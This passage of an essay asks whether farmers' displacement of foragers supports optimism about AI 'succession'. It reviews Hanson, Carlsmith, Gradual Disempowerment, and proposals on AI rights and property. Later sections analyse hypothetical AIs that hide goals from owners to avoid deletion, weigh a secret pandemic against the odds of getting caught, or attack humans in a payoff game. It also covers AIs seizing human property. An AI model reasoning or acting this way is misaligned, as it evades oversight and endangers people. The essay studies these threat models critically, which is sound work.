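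The size of the fall also depends on how geneticists estimate it. With the method that first revealed the pattern, the same peaceful simulation produced a fall of less than threefold, but adding violence hardly changed that figure either. The missing male lines are therefore poor evidence of mass killing, though they aren't strong evidence of peace. Guyon and colleagues suggest that clans may have grown at different rates partly because some had more resources or higher status, and a clan can die out from generations of poverty as well as from war.

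### Grain, taxes and forced labour

States may have reduced feuding, but they also took food and labour from their subjects. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that this was easiest where people grew cereals. Wheat stands in plain view, ripens all at once, and keeps for years after harvest. A tax collector who arrives at the right time can measure the crop, take a fifth of it and use it to feed soldiers all winter. Cassava can stay in the ground for a year or more but rots soon after harvest, so growers can dig up a little at a time and a collector would have to keep coming back.

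In Scott's account, early states were also short of people, because farmers who disliked taxes and compulsory labour could leave. Rulers therefore fought wars largely to capture workers. Mesopotamian tablets list captive women and their children among the workers in state textile workshops. Bogaard and colleagues describe how the Inka later moved whole communities in the Andes to farm and fight for the state.

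The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested the connection between grain and states in 2022. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar says hierarchy was more likely where cereals had a greater productivity advantage over tubers such as cassava and yams. Productive land in general did not have this effect. Societies that lived on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that didn't farm, according to the summary of the paper in a replication study with the same title, *The Origin of the State*. If the three economists are right, states arose because elites could seize the harvest, not because farming produced so much food.

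Grain alone can't have produced states, since farmers in southwestern Asia grew cereals for thousands of years without one. Nor was grain always necessary. Hawaiian chiefs ruled large, steeply unequal societies that lived on taro and sweet potatoes, and Andean farmers could store potatoes for years by freeze-drying them. Scott may also underrate what people got in return for taxes, such as irrigation works and protection from raiders. Feinman (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, stresses that institutions influence whether a society becomes as unequal as it could. Storable grain probably made taxation and forced labour easier without making them inevitable.

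### When ordinary people came out ahead

The economic historian Gregory Clark claims in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He argues that before industry, better tools and crops mostly increased the population, so the extra food had to feed more people. This is probably an overstatement for England and the Netherlands, where many households owned clocks, books and crockery by 1800. The claim looks more accurate for survival. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected records of child deaths and found that close to half of all children died before growing up, both among recent foragers and in farming societies before modern medicine.

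Industrialization was slow to change this, even in Britain, where it began. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then began to catch up. Life expectancy in England was about 40 in 1850, roughly the same as under Elizabeth I, and did not begin to rise steadily until about 1870. In much of Asia and Africa, the large gains came after 1945. Global life expectancy was about 46 in 1950 and is about 73 now, and fewer than one child in twenty now dies before five.

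Ordinary descendants in the richest countries therefore did not clearly gain from farming until about 11,000 years after it began, and most others gained later still. Most descendants never saw these gains. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, some 9 billion of them before 8000 BC. Such figures are partly guesswork, but on any similar estimate, more than four fifths of the people born since farming began were born before 1850.

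Farming deserves some of the credit for the later gains. Laboratories need people who don't have to find their own food, and no foraging society ever built one. But farming was at most a necessary condition. Farmers lived for more than 10,000 years without antibiotics, and most farming societies never industrialised on their own. Crediting farming with everything it made possible would also mean counting famines, plantation slavery and world wars.

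Crediting the displacement of foragers with later gains such as medicine is a further claim. Commandos cleared the San from land where farmers wanted to graze sheep, and medicine would hardly have developed more slowly without that pasture. Britain is a harder case, because industry began there and farmers had largely replaced its foragers. But although industry required Britain to have farmers, it didn't require the earlier inhabitants to leave so few descendants. Settlers in California were killing the Yuki in the 1850s, when English wages were finally rising.

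### Whose welfare counts

Even if we knew exactly how everyone lived, people would disagree about whether farming was good, because they disagree about how to weigh the number of lives against how good each one is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 5 million foragers with a welfare of 10 each, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Farming eventually replaces them with 200 million people whose welfare is 6 each.

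| | People | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging world | 5 million | 10 | 50 million |
| Farming world | 200 million | 6 | 1,200 million |

On the *total view*, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare, so the farming world is 24 times as good. It would still be better if each farmer's welfare were only 0.3, since 200 million × 0.3 is 60 million. More generally, on this view a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live very well, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but many take it as a reason to reject the total view.

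On the *average view*, the farming world is worse, because average welfare has fallen from 10 to 6. Recent progress doesn't necessarily reverse this. Suppose that 85 percent of the people born since farming began had a welfare of 6 and the most recent 15 percent have 12. Their average is

0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 12 = 6.9,

which is still well below the foragers' 10. A long and prosperous future could raise it above 10. But the average view has an odd implication of its own: if everyone else is at 10, it counts the birth of a happy child at 9 as a change for the worse, even though the child is glad to be alive and nobody else loses anything.

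On *person-affecting views*, what matters instead is whether a change is better or worse for particular people. Suppose 3 million of the foragers adopt farming and rise from 10 to 11, because they no longer go hungry in winter, while the other 2 million lose their land and fall to 2. The adopters gain 3 million units and the displaced foragers lose 16 million. On the usual version of the view, the 200 million later people don't offset that loss, because never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. By the same reasoning, a farmer's child who grew up short and often ill wasn't made worse off by farming, since without it she would never have been born.

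A defender of the total view can say that later gains outweigh the losses of displaced foragers, but that doesn't mean the foragers were compensated. A patient who recovers after a painful operation is compensated, because the person who suffered the pain also gets the benefit. The benefits of farming went to other people, in most cases thousands of years later, and by then the foragers were dead and could not be repaid. Penicillin, for example, came too late to help the San children whom commandos captured in 1774. Some foragers might have accepted hardship for their grandchildren's sake, but their grandchildren didn't benefit either, and many foragers had no grandchildren.

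## How far the comparison with AI holds

Even if farming had turned out well for everyone, including displaced foragers, that would be a reason for optimism about AI only if AI resembles farming in the respects that made farming turn out well, which is premise (4). Some differences between the two put humans in a worse position than foragers were in, and others put them in a better one.

### Marriage and labour

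A forager could marry a farmer, and their children would be ordinary farmers. Humans and AIs can't have children together, so AIs can't absorb humans in this way, which counts against optimism.

Hanson's nearest substitute is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer model of a particular person's brain that others can run and copy. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that ems may remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks for a long time, and he considers them far more human. A person with an em would in some sense have joined the winners. In the Info-Tech interview, he sees a substantial chance that ems will be the first human-level AI, but the only figure he commits to is at least 1 percent. So far, the most capable AIs have all been trained networks, not copies of brains.

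Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the historian Ian Morris for 80,000 Hours in 2023, doubted that merging people with machines would work any better. He pointed out that engineers didn't learn to fly by attaching birds to machines, and that the best a bird can do with an aeroplane is ride inside it.

Farmers also wanted workers, so they captured some foragers, such as the San children whom Cape farmers held as "apprentices", and kept them alive. An AI that did every job better and more cheaply than a human would have no reason to capture people and no economic reason to keep them alive. Losing that protection seems to matter more than avoiding capture, since the captives at least survived and many had children.

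### Speed

Farming took thousands of years to spread. At one kilometre a year, farmers would have taken about twenty generations to reach foragers 500 kilometres away. In his 2023 Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again*, Hanson expects the next transition to last roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. A decade would give people barely enough time to retrain for new jobs and too little to work out new laws.

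But speed has one advantage. The benefits of farming came thousands of years too late for the people harmed by the shift to it. If AI packs thousands of years of change into one lifetime, which Hanson thinks possible, someone who loses a job at the start could still be alive to use the new medicines and to be compensated for the loss.

### Design

The Ertebølle people had no influence over what the incoming farmers wanted, whereas developers choose what their AIs learn from, test them, and can decide not to release them. In Quillette, Hanson argues that an AI's values will roughly be those its makers and customers choose, and that both will test it carefully because they suffer most of the harm from mistakes. Developers' influence over AI is probably the difference that most favours optimism, provided that their methods work and that the people harmed by a mistake can correct it.

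That second condition may fail. Hanson divides the world into AIs, the people who own AIs or what AIs need, and everyone else. He expects the first two groups to gain wealth relative to the third, which today includes almost everybody. If the change came suddenly, he says, most humans might starve without enough charity, so he recommends insuring against it. Owners would be somewhat like adopters. Careful design could make AIs serve their owners perfectly without helping anyone else.

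### Experience

Farmers could enjoy their lives or suffer in them, but it is uncertain whether AIs can. One commenter on an Overcoming Bias post imagined showing the modern world to a forager, who would find most of it incomprehensible but would still recognise families, love and beauty. The commenter thought the same forager would see nothing to care about in a future of empty houses kept spotless by machines whose only goal was cleaning.

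If AIs have experiences, their numbers could make succession far better or far worse than farming. If there is a 10 percent chance that AIs feel anything, and there will be 1,000 of them for every human alive today, the expected number of AIs with feelings is 100 per human. On the total view, their welfare could then easily outweigh ours, whether it is very good or dreadful. Another commenter on the same post worried about people secretly torturing digital minds on a basement server. The number of AIs makes the outcome matter more, but it doesn't make a good or bad outcome more likely.

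### Whether AIs are descendants

Hanson's general answer to those who think such differences count against AI is that AIs will be humanity's own descendants. In Quillette, he compares people who fear AI to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber and attack those who stayed. He says it could make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but it makes no sense to treat one possible kind of descendant as an enemy before then.

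The history of farming is a problem for this argument. The farmers who reached Denmark were descended from foragers, mostly in Anatolia. They had the same kind of body and the same emotions as the Ertebølle people, and presumably loved their children as much, yet the Ertebølle people disappeared. Hanson could reply that AIs learn from the writings of people all over the world, so they descend from humanity in general. But AIs could descend from humanity in this way without having any attachment to the people who are alive.

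It is also unclear why people should care what natural selection favours. One commenter on Overcoming Bias gave the example of therapsids, the group of animals from which mammals evolved. The early therapsids are all extinct, and having mice among their descendants did them no good. A therapsid that could foresee the future would have had no obvious reason to prefer mice to a similar animal descended from lizards.

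Hanson relies on AIs resembling us as well as descending from us. He expects developers to make AIs think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into jobs shaped for humans. He also expects the laws that protect retirees' savings to restrain AIs. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says Hanson gives too little argument for assuming that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. A person can fit a job well and care only about the pay. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans would hold if AIs had most of the physical power. There is a precedent in the Cape, where trekboers ignored the legal boundary of Bushmanland and nobody could make them respect it.

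A commenter under Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on another point, arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have no sense of belonging to one side. AIs might be equally divided, and any AI that tried to organise a revolt would risk exposure every time it approached another. This is a decent argument against a sudden coup, but it is much less reassuring about slow displacement, which needs no conspiracy. Europe's foragers lost their land to early farmers even though the farmers were so divided that they massacred one another at Talheim.

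### Whether human values would drift anyway

Hanson's other reply is that future humans would also have values alien to people today, so it is inconsistent to fear alien values only in AIs. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified foragers or ancient Greeks would be by the present if they had time to think about it. But he accepts for the sake of argument that human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards. He argues that this would give people who care about the future a reason to influence human values more, not to worry less about AI.

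Choosing what values future people will have needn't mean brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the world with paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Nobody has altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with this kind of control over future people, and he credits Hanson with noticing a real problem.

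Carlsmith doubts that Hanson's case is helped by the fact that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix human values permanently. Nearly any being is glad to have been given the values it has, he argues, even one that wants to cause as much suffering as possible. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would have approved of how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have convinced him that it was wrong, its abolition was an improvement by his own standards.

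Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks competition and chance have changed values much more than reasoning has. On his account, the Greeks might have remained horrified however long they reflected. In that case, it is hard to see why their example would be comforting.

Hanson's position is consistent, but it should not persuade others. He told Info-Tech that he gives little weight to wanting the future to share all his cultural values. Someone who does care about those values has no reason to stop because cultural drift already threatens them. The argument from drift also concerns only the distant future. It doesn't address whether AI would endanger people alive today, a danger that changes in values between human generations seldom pose.

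AI values might also drift further than human values. In the Overcoming Bias comments, a reply that appears to be Hanson's argued that the range of human values is already terrifying enough. Others answered that biology limits what people can come to want, while nothing comparable limits a machine, and that developers can edit a digital mind directly. Another commenter noticed a tension between Hanson's two replies, one emphasising drift and the other relying on inheritance. If competition changes AIs quickly, ten generations of it could remove the friendliness that the first AIs inherited from people.

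### Whether the old world grew together

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson argues that one small AI project outgrowing and destroying everything else would be unprecedented. He writes that large parts of the earlier world "exploded together" in the human, farming and industrial revolutions. Critics have replied that each revolution started with a small group: perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa, up to a million in Mesopotamia and a few million in Britain. The other human species are extinct, and foragers have nearly disappeared.

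Hanson is right that farming began in more than one place, but that didn't help the people who lived between those places. LaPolice and colleagues' estimates suggest that few of Europe's foragers joined the farmers, so most did not belong to a society that grew.

In the Overcoming Bias comments, a commenter who appears to be Hanson wrote that farmers "didn't exterminate all foragers" and that industrial societies aren't exterminating traditional farmers. Someone replied that foragers had survived only where farmers couldn't easily reach them or didn't want the land. The reply is mostly right about groups that kept foraging, as the San and the northern Agta show, but it leaves out places like the eastern Maghreb, where foragers survived by taking up herding.

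Whether farming spread suddenly depends on the measure. It took roughly 10,000 years to cover most of the world, which is very slow compared with a human life. But by Hanson's figures the forager economy doubled only every 250,000 years, so farming took over in

10,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.04

of a doubling. Today's economy doubles in about fifteen years, and 0.04 of that is seven months. The same calculation for industry, which spread over some 200 years in a world that had been doubling every thousand, gives about three years. These are rough figures, and nothing guarantees that transitions keep the same proportions. Still, if Hanson wants to measure history in doublings, the farming precedent suggests a takeover much faster than his decade.

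His argument works better for its original purpose, which was to show that a single AI company probably won't conquer the world. An optimist needs to show instead that people outside the companies will share in the growth.

### Institutions that need people

Displaced foragers fared better when farmers needed something from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about everyone alive today. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. They add that AI could end that dependence even if every AI does what its operators want.

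For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have depended on living believers, which has limited the damage they could do.

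A hypothetical budget shows how the incentive could disappear. Suppose a government raises 90 units of tax from people's work and 10 from AI companies, and spends 10 units on schools. Closing the schools would eventually make people 20 percent less productive and cost the government 18 units in lost tax, so it keeps them open. Now suppose people's work brings in only 5 of the 100 units. Closing the schools would still save 10 units but would cost only 1. A government that cared about children would keep the schools open anyway, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

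Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing many citizens and often give citizens less say in government. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which humans stay comfortable but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which humans struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and power. They illustrate relative disempowerment with the present-day culture of Indigenous peoples in North America, which they say is in some ways more vibrant than ever but has little influence on the societies around it. This is a strange example of a mild outcome, because settlers killed many Indigenous people in places like California before any such revival.

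They also think partial remedies could backfire. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could live without jobs, but they would rely entirely on a state that no longer needed them.

One of several objections to the argument, made in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is that it assumes institutions are now aligned with people well enough to correct their own mistakes, and that if this is wrong, everything built on it needs re-examination. Early history gives this objection some support. If Scott is right, the first states badly needed people and captured them to meet that need. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to give them rights.

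People can also become less useful and still be treated well. Norway has large oil revenues and treats its citizens very well. But it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the different objection that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AIs that really share human aims could be very good, and refusing might be a serious mistake. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear. That is plausible while people can still vote out a government or withhold their work, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that these remedies could weaken together, as the Agta's protections did when loggers and settlers cleared the forest.

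On this point, the forager record supports *Gradual Disempowerment* better than the optimists' view. It shows that being needed was one of the few protections foragers had, though it doesn't show that institutions must abandon people they no longer need.

### Who judges farming

Nearly everyone who calls farming a success grew up in a society that farming made possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ian Morris imagines telling an ice-age forager that the world's output will grow thirtyfold. The forager might like the idea, but that growth would require permanent villages, new diseases, chiefs, kings and long days behind a plough, and everything the forager valued would disappear. Morris thinks thirtyfold growth would transform today's world just as thoroughly, and at 3.5 percent a year, output would grow that much in about a century.

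In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argues that the way people get their energy strongly influences what they value. Foragers tend to dislike anyone who sets himself above others. Farmers mostly came to accept the rule of kings, lords and husbands as natural, because large farming societies worked better with a hierarchy. People in industrial societies have largely turned against inherited rank and violence. If he is right, a medieval peasant's contentment is poor evidence that farming was good, because farming shaped both the peasant's life and the standards he judged it by.

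Hanson takes a similar view in a debate that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson says that farming changed people's values and that wealth is now partly changing them back. He suggests that modern people are "hyper-farmers at work" and foragers at home. That might make us slightly better judges than the peasant, though we have never had to live as foragers.

Foragers aren't neutral judges either, because foraging shaped what they valued. The comparison should therefore rely on standards that both sides share. Parents in every kind of society want their children to live, and hardly anyone wants to go hungry or be driven from home. Early farming did badly on child survival, while recent industrial societies do extremely well.

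The difficulty is worse with AI. Farming changed people's values slowly and without anyone intending it, but a developer could quickly and deliberately train an AI to approve of succession, and its approval would then be no evidence that succession is good.

### Three past transitions

Hanson generalises from three transitions: the rise of humans, farming and industry. Suppose an optimist counts all three as successes. Three successes in a row would happen one time in eight if each transition had an independent 50 percent chance of going badly, and about one time in twenty if that chance were 63 percent. Three cases therefore can't rule out very high risks, even if AI belongs in the same series.

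The count also depends on whose outcomes are considered. Among those already there before each change, the other human species went extinct, most foragers nearly disappeared as independent peoples, and farmers had a mixed but far better outcome under industry. Living humans will be in that position in the next transition, so this is the more relevant way to count, and it gives one tolerable result out of three. This sample is just as small, though, and can't show that AI will be a disaster.

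*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether such trends apply at all. It gives the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. The sensible way to answer is to work out what the bomb would do, and it is irrelevant that past economic changes took decades. The essay argues that we should likewise reason about AI from what a very intelligent system could do. In a reply under the essay, a commenter who appears to be Hanson complained that the critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would develop and was relying on what was merely possible.

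Each has a point. Trends are useful when their causes persist, and knowing whether they persist requires some understanding of those causes. Morris tells a story about a turkey that eats its corn safely for 300-odd days and concludes, just before Thanksgiving, that it will always be safe. He still prefers to start from long-run trends, but he wants to know what drives them and what could interrupt them. The causes of the good outcomes in farming's case seem to have included intermarriage, the need for labour and empty land to retreat to. Intermarriage is missing with AI and the need for labour may soon be, so the trend loses much of its support.

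### Why the story appeals to people

Many clever people find succession attractive even though the comparison is shaky. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered an explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He thinks ideas often spread because they relieve a conflict in people's minds. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could be catastrophic, but like nearly everyone, they want to see themselves as heroes. People also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

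A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves all of this by making the developer a hero and the future good. Kulveit expects people to assemble such stories from ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel, that AIs are our children, and that progress is inevitable. The farming analogy fits his description well because it makes succession look natural and familiar.

None of this shows that succession would be bad. People can believe something true for comforting reasons, and Kulveit says he is explaining why the idea spreads, not judging whether it is correct, though he does think it false and dangerous and lists some reasons in an appendix. A commenter objected that people shouldn't explain their opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. That seems fair, since people who warn of catastrophe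 can also see themselves as heroes.

If people near the AI industry would find succession appealing whether or not it was good, the number who find it appealing is no evidence either way. Kulveit's more direct criticism, in an appendix, is that defenders of succession often argue that some form of it might be desirable one day, then act as though they had defended the form that will happen if nobody intervenes. The farming analogy can lead to the same mistake. A transition can leave the earlier people in place, as in the eastern Maghreb, but that doesn't make this outcome likely for people who can't join, aren't needed and have about a decade to adjust.

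## What the forager record implies for peaceful coexistence with AI

Some writers expect humans to end up in roughly that position but are still hopeful. They think law, trade and decent treatment could let people live well beside much richer and more capable AIs. Foragers' experience is relevant because they lived beside stronger neighbours for thousands of years, although these writers usually prefer to compare humans with aristocrats.

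### Barnett's case

Matthew Barnett defends a peaceful disempowerment in which humans' share of wealth, prestige and decision-making could fall very low. A future in which AIs took everyone's savings or heated the atmosphere until people died wouldn't qualify as peaceful.

Barnett's case is partly moral. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to exist only to serve them, and who forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it develops harmless wishes. Most people would be horrified by this. Barnett thinks AI developers commonly aim at something very similar, and that it makes no moral difference that an AI's mind runs on chips. If an AI has the kind of mind that deserves freedom, he argues, it should be free to become powerful, as a human child is. He still favours caution, because people know much less about how AIs will behave than about how children grow up.

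In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett also makes a practical case. An AI whose owner can delete it at any time has good reason to hide any goals the owner doesn't share. If the law let it earn money and own things, it could often pursue those goals openly. His example is an AI of about human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, someone may switch it off, so it does better to take a job and buy them.

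A commenter replied that the AI would get even more paperclips if it could own property and also secretly start a pandemic. Suppose the AI would double its wealth if the people it dealt with died, and had a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so the crime would be profitable on average. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties can usually find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. The commenter answered that this bargain would amount to extortion, and that another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. Property gives an AI something to lose, but someone still has to be able to catch it reliably. To deter a crime that would multiply its wealth tenfold, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 90 percent.

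### The trade game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein formalize the practical case as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match the owner's, the owner gains by deleting or retraining it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. A capable AI can foresee this. In the game, each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, or ignore the other. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's listed first.

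| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Two neighbouring groups that both take up farming and end up worse off face the same dilemma.

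Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to attacking, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving them less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money.

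Contracts work better because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce thousands of small deals like this, though they could not enforce a contract not to wipe out the other side, because no victim would survive to sue. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI also needs the right to own property, so that its owner can't take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damages it.

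Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Suppose trade is worth *T* in total, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability *p*. Trading is the better choice if

*pT* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1,000 ÷ (*T* − 4,000).

When *T*, the value of trade, is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate. When *T* is 6,000, it has to be more than 50 percent sure, and when *T* is 14,000, only 10 percent. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack before a side that doubts the other will risk it. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before the AIs become dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

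Trade also has to last. In the model, later deals count as much as earlier ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If there is a 0.1 percent chance after each deal that trade will end for good, the expected number of deals is 1,000, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than attacking is worth. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06 percent.

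A lot depends on how long humans will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think it could be a long time, even if AIs become better at everything. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because human labor doesn't use chips.

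But people do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs are short of energy, the AIs' incentive would be to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark". Foragers were in a similar position. Their farming neighbours were short of land, and foragers needed far more of it per person than farmers did.

### Owners who do no work

Guive Assadi thinks humans could be safe even if they had no work to sell and lived entirely on rents and dividends. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have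 the same reason to leave human owners alone.

This resembles Hanson's argument about retirees. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan (2026) raised the obvious objection that AIs could agree to rob only owners who produce nothing, so productive owners would have little to fear. Assadi replied that every AI will become obsolete when better ones arrive, so each has reason to want the property of the obsolete protected. That is a good reply if AI progress continues and old AIs can't upgrade themselves to keep up.

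Filan also worried that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of seizing human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other.

He also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all the land and most factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years. This is good evidence that mass confiscation is a mistake, but that didn't stop the Bolsheviks from doing it, and the landowners never got their estates back.

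### Aristocrats and capital

Barnett instead compares humans to landowners, who fared better than foragers. Before industrialisation, a small aristocracy in many countries owned most of the capital and ran politics. Within one or two centuries it had lost most of that power. Yet many aristocrats did well, some by investing in industry, and others lived comfortably without adapting much. Barnett argues that this was because most industrial wealth was new and didn't come at their expense.

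He took the comparison from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had used it as a warning to people who expect humans to stay in charge because they own the capital. Aristocrats seemed ideally placed to dominate the new economy, since canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment. Millidge gives several reasons why they didn't:

- The most profitable kind of capital changed from land to factories.
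- Much of the growth came from new firms that started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.
- A landlord knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not what a site was worth to a mill owner, so the mill owner kept much of the gain.
- Managers understood their businesses far better than the people who had invested in them, so owners had less control than they seemed to.

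He expects all of this to happen again with AI, probably faster.

A small loss of share in each round of growth adds up. Suppose humans own the whole economy at the start, and their wealth grows by 50 percent each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times as large and humans are about 58 times as rich, but they own less than 6 percent of it. If the economy doubled every few months, as Hanson thinks it might, this would take a few years.

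Barnett and Millidge could both accept this example. Millidge also thinks that people might live in extraordinary comfort as their share shrinks, and that many aristocrats' descendants are better off than their ancestors were. But he wants humans to keep control for as long as they can, until they can upgrade themselves enough to live with AIs as equals. They would do this by not building AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own.

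The average in the example also hides large differences. Someone who starts with nothing still has nothing after a 58-fold increase. If land prices rose along with the economy, landowners would do very well, while renters might not be able to afford a place to live.

### Losing everything legally

A participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong argued that AI companies could take nearly everything from ordinary people without breaking a law. They could use manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying, as companies legally do now, but with far more skill. The participant cited enclosure in England, in which landowners turned common land and shared fields into private farms, mostly through acts of Parliament. Many villagers had grazed a cow or gathered firewood there by custom, and those who couldn't prove a legal right usually got nothing.

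Another participant objected that England then led the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised living standards for every class. The first replied that most of the villagers stayed poor labourers until they died, and that the claim was that "we won't be fine", not that nobody ever would be. The same disagreement arises over whether farming turned out well. The objector added that such reforms usually create more winners than losers. The first participant replied that the winners this time could be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans.

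Another participant pointed out that the law already protects pensioners and others who don't work. One reply was that it does so because voters expect to grow old themselves, and because people who can't work often have relatives who can. AIs might have neither reason to protect humans, though they could have something like the first if Assadi is right that they will fear their own obsolescence.

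The Cherokee case shows that legal protection can fail even for people who do everything asked of them. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without hardship. The Cherokee did so, and set up a government much like the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but within a few years the federal government had removed most of the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

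Assadi argues that this was against America's interests, because it taught other tribes not to trust its treaties and made later wars costlier. That may be true for the country as a whole, but the settlers got the land, while soldiers and taxpayers bore most of the burden of those wars. An AI that gained from taking human property might likewise leave other AIs to deal with the consequences.

### Aristocrats or foragers

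For now, living humans are more like the aristocrats than the foragers. Courts and land registries recognise what humans own, whereas colonial courts mostly ignored foragers' claims. AIs own nothing and work inside human organisations. Assadi thinks this matters a great deal. He regards Tasmania as the most plausible case where the stronger side benefited from taking everything. He expects AIs to be more dangerous if a separate and very powerful AI society suddenly confronts humanity than if many kinds of AI develop gradually within the existing economy.

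But aristocrats had advantages that humans may lack. They could learn to run a factory, marry their children to industrialists' children, and sit in the parliaments that made property law. Humans can't intermarry with AIs and may not be able to learn to do what AIs do. Humans still control parliaments, which is probably their most valuable advantage and one that foragers never had.

Most people also own nothing like an estate, so Barnett's comparison fits a bus driver much less well than it fits someone with a large share portfolio. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, and if AI makes that worthless, having their property recognised won't protect them, because they own so little. They are closer to an Agta family whose forest is disappearing, except that they can vote for a government that taxes those who gain from AI.

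### Conditions for coexistence

Foragers lasted longest beside farmers when they supplied something farmers needed, lived on land farmers didn't want, had claims that someone would enforce, or could leave. With AI, these conditions seem less likely to hold further into the future.

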